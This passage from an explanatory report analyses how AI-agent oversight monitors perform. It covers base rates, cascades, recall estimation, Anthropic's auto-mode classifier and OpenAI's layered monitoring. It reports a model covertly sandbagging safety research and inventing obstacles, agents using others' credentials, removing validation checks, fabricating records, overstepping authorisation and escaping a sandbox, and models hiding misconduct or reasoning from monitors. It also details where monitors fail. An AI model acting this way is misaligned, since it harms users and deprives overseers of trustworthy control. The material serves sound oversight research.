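More than four in five of the SWE-agent runs failed, so a monitor that flagged runs at random would usually have been right. Violations are usually rare among the actions an oversight monitor checks. The monitor in the first section's example had a precision of about 8% when one action in 1,000 was a violation. If violations were ten times rarer, with 100 among 1,000,000 actions, the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate would produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, a precision of 0.9%.

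If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision in this example only from 0.9% to 1.0%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to about 8%. For half the flags to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one in 11,000 legitimate actions. Even the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic reports for its coding agent's check would produce about 4,000 false flags here.

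This is also why precision in one setting is a poor predictor of precision in another. If only 1% of the SWE-agent runs had failed, the loosest threshold would have had a precision of 1.2% instead of 86.4%, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate. To predict how a monitor will perform on new traffic, an operator needs its recall, its false-positive rate and an estimate of the new base rate.

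The argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to systems that search computer logs for break-ins. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a site with a few tens of workstations that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches all of them needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with 70% recall does almost as well, with 58% of its alarms real. Axelsson therefore calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor.

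Axelsson acknowledges assuming the number of intrusions in this example because real figures were hard to get, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact number. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more log data and intrusions were unlikely to increase as fast. The same could easily happen with agents that take more actions every year.

A false-positive rate also needs a stated unit, such as records or events. Axelsson groups the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 gives ten false alarms a day if measured per record and one if measured per event. The gap can be far larger for agents. As calculated earlier, a rate of 0.4% per action produces a false flag in more than half of 200-action sessions. A supplier who advertises "1% false positives" could mean 1% per action or 1% per session.

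By contrast, an unflagged action is almost always legitimate. In the invented case, the monitor leaves 989,911 actions unflagged, and only ten of them are violations. Axelsson sees no cause for concern in the equivalent figure for intrusions. That view is too relaxed for oversight, because 99.99% of unflagged actions would still be legitimate if the monitor were switched off. The ten misses matter because of the harm they could do, which this percentage does not measure.

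### How much precision is enough?

Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on the response. If each flag only leads to a log entry, 10,000 false flags just take up some storage. With the invented costs from the previous section, a pause costs 5 and, if the flag is real, prevents 900 of the 1,000 in harm. Pausing is therefore better than logging if at least one flag in 180 is real, and here about one in 112 is.

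An operator considering a lower threshold should apply this test only to the flags it would add. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. It adds 5 correct flags and about 20,000 false ones, so only about one additional flag in 4,000 is real. Pausing on these flags would cost about 100,000 and prevent 4,500 of harm. Precision averaged over all the flags would obscure how bad this change is.

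*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer break-ins. Acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper analyses policies based on waiting times as a compromise. For AI agents, it is more common to check flagged cases again with a better monitor.

### What a second stage adds

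In a cascade, the second stage examines only what the first has flagged. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, it passes on 81 true flags and about 200 false ones from the 10,089 in the invented case, raising precision from 0.9% to 29%. The last row adds a third stage with the same rates.

| | Cases examined | True flags | False flags | Recall so far | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
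| First stage | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Second stage | 10,089 | 81 | 200 | 81% | 29% |
| Third stage | 281 | 73 | 4 | 73% | 95% |

The improvement is large because the rates multiply. After two stages the false-positive rate is 1% of 2%, or 0.02%, while recall is 90% of 90%, or 81%. If the second stage uses 100 times as much compute per case as the first, the two together use about twice as much as the first alone, compared with 100 times as much if the second stage ran on all the traffic.

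Recall can only fall along the chain, because the ten violations that the first stage misses never reach the second. It therefore makes sense to set the first threshold low. If the first stage had 99% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the second would receive about 50,000 cases and pass on 89 true flags and 1,000 false ones. Recall would be 89% instead of 81%, but the second stage would have to check five times as many cases, and precision would be 8%. OpenAI has made a similar choice. Its first stage consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit, the company designed them to catch as many risks as possible, even if that produces some false alarms.

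Whether to give up recall for precision again depends on severity. The earlier values were 5 for a pause and 0.5 for a second look. If every violation has a harm of 1,000, pausing at every first-stage flag prevents 81,000 of harm, while the pauses add up to about 50,000. Pausing only at flags that the second stage confirms prevents 72,900, while the pauses and second looks add up to about 6,400, so the cascade is clearly better. But if every violation has a harm above about 5,400, pausing at every flag is better, because the harm from the nine violations that the second stage wrongly clears outweighs the benefit of fewer pauses. This comparison ignores the growing burden of each pause as reviewers get busier. An operator could also let the second stage clear minor flags by itself and require stronger evidence before it clears severe ones.

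The arithmetic uses the second stage's error rates on cases that the first stage has flagged. A developer who tests the second stage on ordinary traffic will usually measure lower error rates. This is because the second stage may flag a legitimate action, such as an engineer's request to rotate passwords, for the same reason the first stage did. If the second stage keeps 20% of the false flags instead of 2%, 2,000 remain and precision is about 4%.

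Running two monitors side by side and counting a flag from either can in principle catch violations that one of them misses. Two independent monitors, each with 90% recall, would together have 99% recall and nearly double the false alarms. If they share blind spots and miss the same violations, recall stays at 90% and the operator gets only the additional false alarms and costs.

OpenAI has published a case, reported by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, in which its researchers saw the GPT-6 Astra model add unnecessary steps, abandon working solutions and report nonexistent obstacles during safety research. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour. Another stage that looked for such a decision in the same reasoning would probably have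 missed the behaviour too.

The researchers learned more by comparing the model's performance on matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and some as capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. A difference like this shows up across many sessions even when no single session looks suspicious, but it doesn't establish the motive. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, found no evidence that the underperformance was strategic and suggested that the model may consider such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly.

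### Estimating the misses

Precision is fairly easy to measure. The operator takes a random sample of flags, has people examine them and counts how many are real violations. This also gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate, since the number of legitimate actions is almost the same as the total number of actions. Recall is much harder to measure, because its denominator includes the violations the monitor missed.

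One solution is to examine a random sample of the unflagged cases. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes have not flagged to the next stage, an AI model that reviews the agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use. The company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI. NDTV Profit reports that training runs of the most advanced models and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. For that traffic, the 5% sample provides no estimate of what the reviewer misses.

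Suppose that 200,000 cases have passed the first stage without a flag, and that a 5% sample of 10,000 contains no violation. This doesn't show that there are none. If a share $q$ of the cases are violations, the probability that $n$ sampled cases contain none is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level solves

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

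For 10,000 cases, the limit is 0.03%, so a clean sample is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 60 missed violations in 200,000.

The minimum recall consistent with a clean sample depends on how many real violations the monitor has flagged in the same traffic. If it has flagged 90, recall could be as low as 90 out of 150, or 60%. If it has flagged two, recall could be as low as 3%. Readers can therefore learn little about a monitor's recall from a clean sample unless the company also reports the number of confirmed flags.

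More traffic doesn't help if the sampled share stays at 5%. Each missed violation has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the probability that all $K$ are left out is $0.95^K$. This falls to 5% at about $K = 58$, whether there are 200,000 cases or 200 million. (The 60 above is slightly higher because the formula for $q$ doesn't account for the sample being a noticeable part of the total.) To rule out more than ten misses with a clean sample, the operator would need to examine about a quarter of all unflagged cases.

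In the earlier case with a million actions, the monitor misses ten violations. A 5% sample of the unflagged actions has a 60% chance of containing none of them. If it contains exactly one, the natural estimate is 20 misses, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 110. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the same problem for an automated code grader. A natural sample of 100 items contains two defective ones, so missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

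Jarmak's alternative is a stratified sample of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items, with the results reweighted to match the real proportions. For a monitor, the operator could sample more heavily from cases that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 unflagged cases score in that band, and the operator examines 5,000 of them along with 5,000 of the other 190,000. If the band contains ten violations, this sample will find about five, whereas a simple 5% sample would have about a 90% chance of finding no more than one. But finding no violations in the sample of lower-scoring cases would be consistent with up to 114 violations among them. A concentrated sample measures near misses well, but unfamiliar kinds of violation may get very low scores, so an operator who is worried about those should keep a large random sample.

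All these figures assume that whoever examines the sample recognises a violation. If the next stage detects only 80% of the violations it sees, the limit in the first example rises from 60 to 75. If both stages miss the same kinds of violation, no sample size will reveal them. False alarms can also inflate the estimate. A reviewer model that wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate cases will report ten violations in a clean sample of 10,000, and scaling that up would suggest 200 misses that never happened. People therefore need to check the positive results and some of the negative ones.

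The same formula applies to the automata study's figure of 100% precision. The monitor flagged none of about 63 successful runs, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 4.6%. If the true rate were that high and only 1% of runs failed, precision at the strictest threshold would be about 2%.

### Audits and planted violations

In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's false-negative rate on open-ended real traffic. The company had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, IT Brief UK reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Over tens of millions of sessions, the monitor had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. It had raised no alerts at the highest level in real conversations, but because its recall was unknown, this could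 mean either that no such incidents occurred or that the monitor missed them. OpenAI said it needed more targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the monitor.

Employee reports gave OpenAI one outside check. The company says the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, and some that they had not noticed. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, and the monitor flagged them all, its recall on such incidents could still be as low as 74%. Employees are also most likely to notice conspicuous incidents, which are probably the easiest for a monitor to flag. Some activity was also not monitored at all. IT Brief UK puts the share at less than 0.1%, mostly in custom or local setups. With tens of millions of sessions, that could still be more than 10,000, and they are not a random sample.

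An audit of ordinary traffic extends this check by searching for violations with some method other than the monitor's own flags. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one such method from OpenAI, in which a reasoning model detects and diagnoses what an AI system has done wrong by studying how users respond to it. A user's complaint can reveal a failure that no one had thought to look for and that a monitor may miss if it misjudges the action. But users complain only about what they notice, so an agent that works alone overnight or hides what it has done may draw no complaints.

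OpenAI's account of its monitoring system in October 2026 includes audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Recall is simple to calculate in tests with planted violations because the true answer is known in advance. If a monitor flags all of 300 planted violations, its miss rate for violations of that kind is probably below 1%.

Planted violations may not resemble real ones. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company said in March that the test was easier than real use in several respects. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. To find less predictable failures, OpenAI uses auditor agents, which change a task or its environment, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials,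 removing validation checks and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect these actions, which shows what kinds of violation the monitor misses. But because the auditors deliberately search for failures, their results don't show how often such failures occur in normal work.

Blocking also makes these rates harder to measure. OpenAI notes that safeguards which block actions limit what it can learn about how models would behave without them. If a monitor refuses a suspicious database command, nobody sees what the agent would have done next, so a reviewer has to judge from the transcript whether the flag was correct. For minor flags, an operator can get better evidence by letting a small random share of the flagged actions go ahead and recording what happens. For a command that might delete the database, running the test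 on a copy is safer.

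## How does a check before each action decide what to block?

Auto mode, the pre-action check in Anthropic's Claude Code, uses an AI model to approve or refuse the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans that August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic has published the design and some error rates, and an outside research team has tested the system on harder cases.

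### From a request to a verdict

Suppose the user from the first section asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent first reads the project's contributor guide to learn how the team names its branches. Auto mode always allows this, because reading a file is on a fixed list of operations that cannot change anything. The agent then saves a list of candidate branches to a file in the project folder. Auto mode allows this too, because the user can review the edit later through version control, which keeps the project's earlier versions. Neither action reaches the classifier, the AI model that does the checking.

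Next, the agent issues a command to delete the matching branches on the shared server. According to Anthropic's March description of the system, the classifier checks shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to a subagent. Users can exempt commands, such as a code formatter, but auto mode suspends any exemption broad enough to cover arbitrary code, because the most damaging commands would then skip the check.

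The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. In this case, it receives the request and the delete command, but not the agent's remark that the branches look abandoned or the server's list of who created them.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent's arguments cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes the tool output because it could contain instructions planted by an attacker. The classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far when Anthropic gave it everything. It missed the fewest such actions when it received only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

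But the classifier can't check many of the facts. If the agent deletes a branch that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a listing or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. According to its current documentation, the classifier also reads the project's standing instructions for the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

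The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage takes the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Because the input is the same, the system can reuse most of the first stage's processing, so the second stage needs less computation. However, both stages also lack any facts missing from that input, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

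Both stages follow instructions to judge what an action would really do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script that assembles a command, the classifier evaluates the assembled command. It then compares the action with a list of block rules. In March there were more than twenty, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
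- trusting something without good reason, such as code from an unknown source
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work

The classifier next checks whether an exception applies, such as installing a package the project already lists, and finally whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. The branch deletion fails this check because the request was too vague to authorise it.

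Subagents need an extra check because they receive the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so everything in that instruction would look authorised. The classifier therefore examines the task before the main agent hands it over. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end, but if it flags something then, it only attaches a warning to the results.

### What happens after a block

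When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. In most sessions, the reason is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

Sometimes the safer way is to write the same action more clearly. One rule blocks a command that deletes a folder when the folder's name is stored in a variable, because the classifier can't tell what the command would delete. If the agent writes out the folder's name and tries again, that block no longer applies. In the branch case, the agent could delete only the local copies or ask the user.

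Under the current rules, an approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so it isn't enough for the user to reply that the agent "can delete branches". She would have to name the particular branches on the shared server. An approval normally covers one action. Restrictions can be less precise. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

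After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action. In March, runs with no user present ended at that point. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long unattended job, but it also removes the limit on how often an agent can try again.

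Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier doesn't return a usable answer. An outage therefore stops work that needs checking rather than letting commands run unchecked.

Anthropic's configuration guide divides auto mode's block rules into soft denies and hard denies. A soft deny covers actions that are destructive but sometimes wanted, such as a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. An exception or a specific request from the user can clear it. A hard deny applies whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, and organisations can add their own. To go ahead despite a hard deny, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

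A hard deny applies regardless of consent, but the classifier still has to recognise the action. The rules are written in plain English, and the model that interprets them can misjudge what a command does. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate deny rule that Claude Code applies before it consults the classifier. This rule matches patterns in the command without using judgement, so it may miss the same operation written differently.

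### The error rates that Anthropic reported

Anthropic published these results on 25 March 2026. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test set | Type of error | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
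| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false flags it received. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught, and 4% of the leaks. If one action in 1,000 were a real violation (an invented base rate) and the classifier missed 17% of violations, the second stage would raise precision from about 1% to 17%, so five out of six blocks would still be mistaken.

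The 17% figure is quite uncertain because it represents nine misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. The 5.7% figure for data leaks is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but it describes leaks that Anthropic generated for the test.

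The 52 actions are also a selective sample, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those are probably harder for a classifier to detect as well, so the miss rate for all overeager actions could be higher than 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the agent tried a force push. The classifier identified the force push but counted the request as permission for it. In other cases, it counted the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one. In terms of the expected-loss rule, it estimated the severity correctly but set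 its confidence that the action was a violation too low.

This is hard to fix by making the classifier stricter. The words "clean up" do authorise something, and a classifier that ignored them would block much of what users want. Anthropic said in March that it had tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good. The current rule that an approval must name the dangerous detail addresses the same weakness, but Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for the 52 actions.

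*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails on this skill. Its main test has 40 scenarios, each with four different authorisation contexts. The correct answer depends on what the user has permitted, so a guardrail needs to do more than recognise dangerous operations.

### A session of 500 checked actions

With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 500 legitimate checked actions would have two false blocks on average. The probability of at least one is

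$$1 - 0.996^{500} \approx 87\%.$$

If every false block paused the agent until the user responded, someone who left it working overnight would usually find it waiting in the morning. Auto mode lets the agent continue after a block, so if each retry takes a minute, false blocks delay the session by only about two minutes.

The first stage alone would produce about 42 false blocks in the same session. Even if the agent recovered from each one, it would reach the limit of twenty blocks twice, and the user would have to step in. With both stages, the agent would reach that limit through false blocks alone after about 5,000 checked actions.

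These calculations assume errors are independent, but real false blocks probably come in clusters. At the same average rate, clustering would leave more sessions with no false blocks and a few sessions with many. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If it has no record that a storage server belongs to the company, it may block every upload to that server. An administrator can fix this by adding the server to a list of trusted infrastructure.

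Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the 10,000 tool calls include file reads and other actions that never reach the classifier. If half of the calls were such actions, the rate per checked action would be 0.8%, and the session would have four false blocks.

As a rough comparison from one customer, Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, have included a block since mid-May. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would account for that 10% if each session had about 26 checked actions. Gusto's sessions may typically be short, or the classifier's false-positive rate may be lower than it was in March.

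When a block was correct, letting the agent continue gives it another chance to get an unauthorised action past the classifier. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at something the user never authorised, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the errors were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one attempt got through before three blocks in a row brought in the user. The real chance is probably lower, because the classifier will usually judge similar commands in the same way. In the expected-loss rule, block-and-continue lowers the cost of interruption ($c$) but somewhat raises the share of harm left ($m$). That is a good trade for an overeager agent that accepts the refusal, but a worse one for an agent determined to reach a particular result.

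### A test on ambiguous permissions

Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they could cover and whether they concerned a test system or a live one.

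A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised in each request. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's jobs with that ticket number in the stated queue. Other people had jobs with very similar names. The researchers ran the requests in isolated containers in April 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and checked each of the 253 actions that would have changed something.

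| | Violations blocked | Violations allowed | Legitimate actions blocked | Legitimate actions allowed | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Edits inside the project (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Auto mode allows edits inside the project without a check, so it missed every violation made through those edits. This happened most often when the agent was deleting stored files. If the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited a project file that recorded what was in storage. It was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier. The size of this gap depends on the test environment, where those files stood in for live systems. Edits to ordinary source code can be reviewed before anyone uses the program. But some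 real projects also contain files that control live infrastructure, and Ji and colleagues point out that a later review is less useful for those.

The branch requests are a better test of the classifier itself, because the agent used only commands that the classifier checked. The classifier allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised deletions. Anthropic had said auto mode would block deletions that followed a vague request to clean up branches, but in April it did not do so reliably.

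Overall, the miss rate was nearly five times the 17% that Anthropic reported. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic measured misses among real overeager actions that somebody had noticed, while Ji and colleagues measured them in situations they had designed to be confusing, with permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues say that the rates are not directly comparable, and that the difference shows how much performance depends on the workload.

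The false-positive rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from everyday work, where most actions are well within the user's permission, whereas every legitimate action in the ambiguous test was close to a forbidden one. Block-and-continue also inflated the ambiguous test's rate. When the classifier blocked the agent from restarting several services at once, the agent tried them one at a time, and each further block counted as another false positive. Service restarts account for 13 of the test's 22 false positives.

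The two tests may also define permission differently. One of the vaguest requests read "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Under the researchers' rule, this authorised the agent to cancel the job. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, so by that standard a refusal could be correct. Some of the 22 false positives may therefore reflect a stricter policy rather than mistakes.

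An operator can't use either miss rate as a forecast for its own agents. If half of a team's violations resembled Anthropic's 52 cases and half resembled the ambiguous ones that the classifier checked, the miss rate would be about 44%. Ambiguous cases could easily make up a substantial share in infrastructure work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark with 69 families of infrastructure tasks, describes harmless but incomplete instructions as common in practice. It found that agents built on various models acted outside the intended limits when given such instructions.

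The independent test covered only one agent model, with one run per request and simulated systems. An AI model decided which actions were violations, although a person who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44. Changing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another Anthropic study, the newer version blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. Neither result shows how the newer version would do on the ambiguous requests.

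Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with all permission checks switched off. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it, a difference of four tasks out of 128. Each request was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. With auto mode, safe completions rose most for service restarts, from 43.8% to 59.4%, and fell slightly for stored files.

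The classifier blocked a larger share of both authorised and unauthorised actions on live systems than on test systems. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The expected-loss rule sets a lower threshold for severe cases, but here that brought a modest improvement in recall with a large increase in false alarms. The classifier was not much better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones, and lowering the threshold can't improve that ability.

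Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of refusing them. Auto mode's classifier can only allow or block each action, and the user normally becomes involved after repeated blocks or when the agent decides to ask. But an operator can add rules that always require the user's confirmation before certain commands run, such as those that push code to the shared server.

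## How does a monitor that runs alongside the agent escalate, and how fast can it stop the work?

OpenAI's monitors for its internal research and coding agents, unlike auto mode, run asynchronously, so how much harm they prevent depends on how much more an agent can do before something stops it.

### One flag, four layers

The agent in the first section seems to have reached an outside server from a sandbox with no internet access. If it was taking part in an internal evaluation, the design that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 could send the case through four layers, each more thorough and more expensive than the last.

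Activation probes screen the traffic first. They run on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described an earlier stage of the same system in August. If the probes missed the escape, the case would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the next layer through OpenAI's random sample.

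Next, a model-based reviewer checks the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool calls for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate the evaluation. Diario TI reports that the reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted. Anthropic, by contrast, removes the agent's explanations before its classifier sees the case. Under OpenAI's approach, an agent might persuade the reviewer to accept a bad action. But the agent's reasoning can contain the best evidence against it, such as a remark that it knows the network is off limits.

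If the reviewer flags the case, an investigative agent takes over. It can look up the purpose of the evaluation, read transcripts from earlier in the agent's work, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. The purpose could settle the matter quickly, because the flag is a false alarm if the evaluation was supposed to give the agent access to that server.

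OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. Security investigators look for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as a sandbox escape. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves further research even if it poses no immediate danger, which could include an agent inventing an obstacle to avoid a task. With a single queue, OpenAI would have to either wake people up for behaviour that isn't urgent or set the alert threshold so high that some escapes waited until morning.

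The last layer compares the agent's transcript with other evidence, including network logs, other system records and information from past incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a human. The comparison is especially useful when the transcript is incomplete or misleading. According to Diario TI, OpenAI believes its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. A network log would show the connection to the outside server regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

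Not every workload (OpenAI's term for a job such as a training run or an evaluation) goes through all four layers. The table combines the accounts in NDTV Profit and Diario TI. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Workload | Activation probes | Reviewer and investigator | Comparison with logs | When an alert can page a human |
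|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of the most advanced models | Skipped | Yes | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex | Skipped | Yes | Yes | Never (paging is off) |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Working hours |
| Less sensitive workloads | Yes | Yes | Skipped | Working hours |

Skipping the probes makes the monitoring stricter, because the reviewer examines all the traffic instead of a selection. When a workload skips the comparison with logs, the security investigator can alert responders directly, based on less evidence.

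The last column shows how false alarms limit the response. OpenAI has said that it can't keep paging on around the clock for every workload because too many alerts are false. Internal Codex traffic therefore gets the most thorough automated examination, but even a severe alert there doesn't page anyone. OpenAI responds less strongly there to the same level of suspicion because paging would wear out its staff.

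NDTV Profit's account doesn't specify which critical alerts pause a workload automatically, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reserves automatic pauses for near-certain cases or also uses them when the evidence is weak but the possible harm is large.

OpenAI has a further reason to keep its monitors from interfering with the agent during training. If a model earned a lower reward whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct, it could learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop it, as OpenAI has observed agents doing. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a monitor, and keeps the sample in training. This preserves the evidence that later flags depend on, but the model may earn a reward for the flagged behaviour. A human can still pause the run.

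### From finished sessions to running jobs

The monitor for internal coding agents that OpenAI described in March 2026 initially reviewed interactions after a session had ended, using the GPT-5.4 Thinking model, IT Brief UK reported. It finished its review within 30 minutes of the session's end and sorted cases by severity, according to Blockchain News. An action from the first minute of a six-hour session could therefore be six and a half hours old when the monitor examined it.

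Waiting until the session ended was adequate for the cases the monitor found, though it meant the monitor couldn't interrupt a session. Over five months it raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read. It raised none at the highest level.

The Hugging Face incident in July exposed the other weakness, incomplete coverage. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest workloads, and did not monitor the evaluations in which the incident began. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system for three weeks from 21 July and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor might also have gone unreviewed between May and July. In March, OpenAI had put the unmonitored share at less than 0.1%.

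Diario TI notes that the test was a pilot, that OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary, and that the testers examined the version used before the October design. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems they found. The test is still the best outside evidence about the system, and it shows that a company can be badly wrong about how much its monitor sees.

By 18 August, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools. It also required monitoring for any use of Astra with tools, because it had concluded on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. The company introduced a deadline for responding to the most serious alerts.

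### The 30-minute rule

When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the August rule, a job keeps running only if someone has shown that nothing is wrong. An unclear case therefore leads to a pause, whereas normally the job would continue until someone had shown a problem.

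Suppose the teams receive 100 top-priority alerts, of which 30 are real, and that half an hour is enough to settle 60% of the real ones and 60% of the false ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| After 30 minutes | Real | False | Pause only if confirmed | August rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as real | 18 | 0 | Pause | Pause |
| Confirmed as false | 0 | 42 | Continue | Continue |
| Still unclear | 12 | 28 | Continue | Pause |

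A team that paused only confirmed violations would leave 12 real ones running. The August rule catches those 12 at the price of 28 unnecessary pauses. If a pause prevents 90% of the harm, as in the earlier invented example, the 40 additional pauses are worthwhile when

$$12 \times 0.9\,H > 40\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad H > 3.7\,c.$$

So the rule makes sense if a violation does at least about four times as much harm as a pause. An escape from a sandbox probably does. The rule would be bad for moderate alerts about an agent that had edited the wrong file, and OpenAI applies it only to the highest level.

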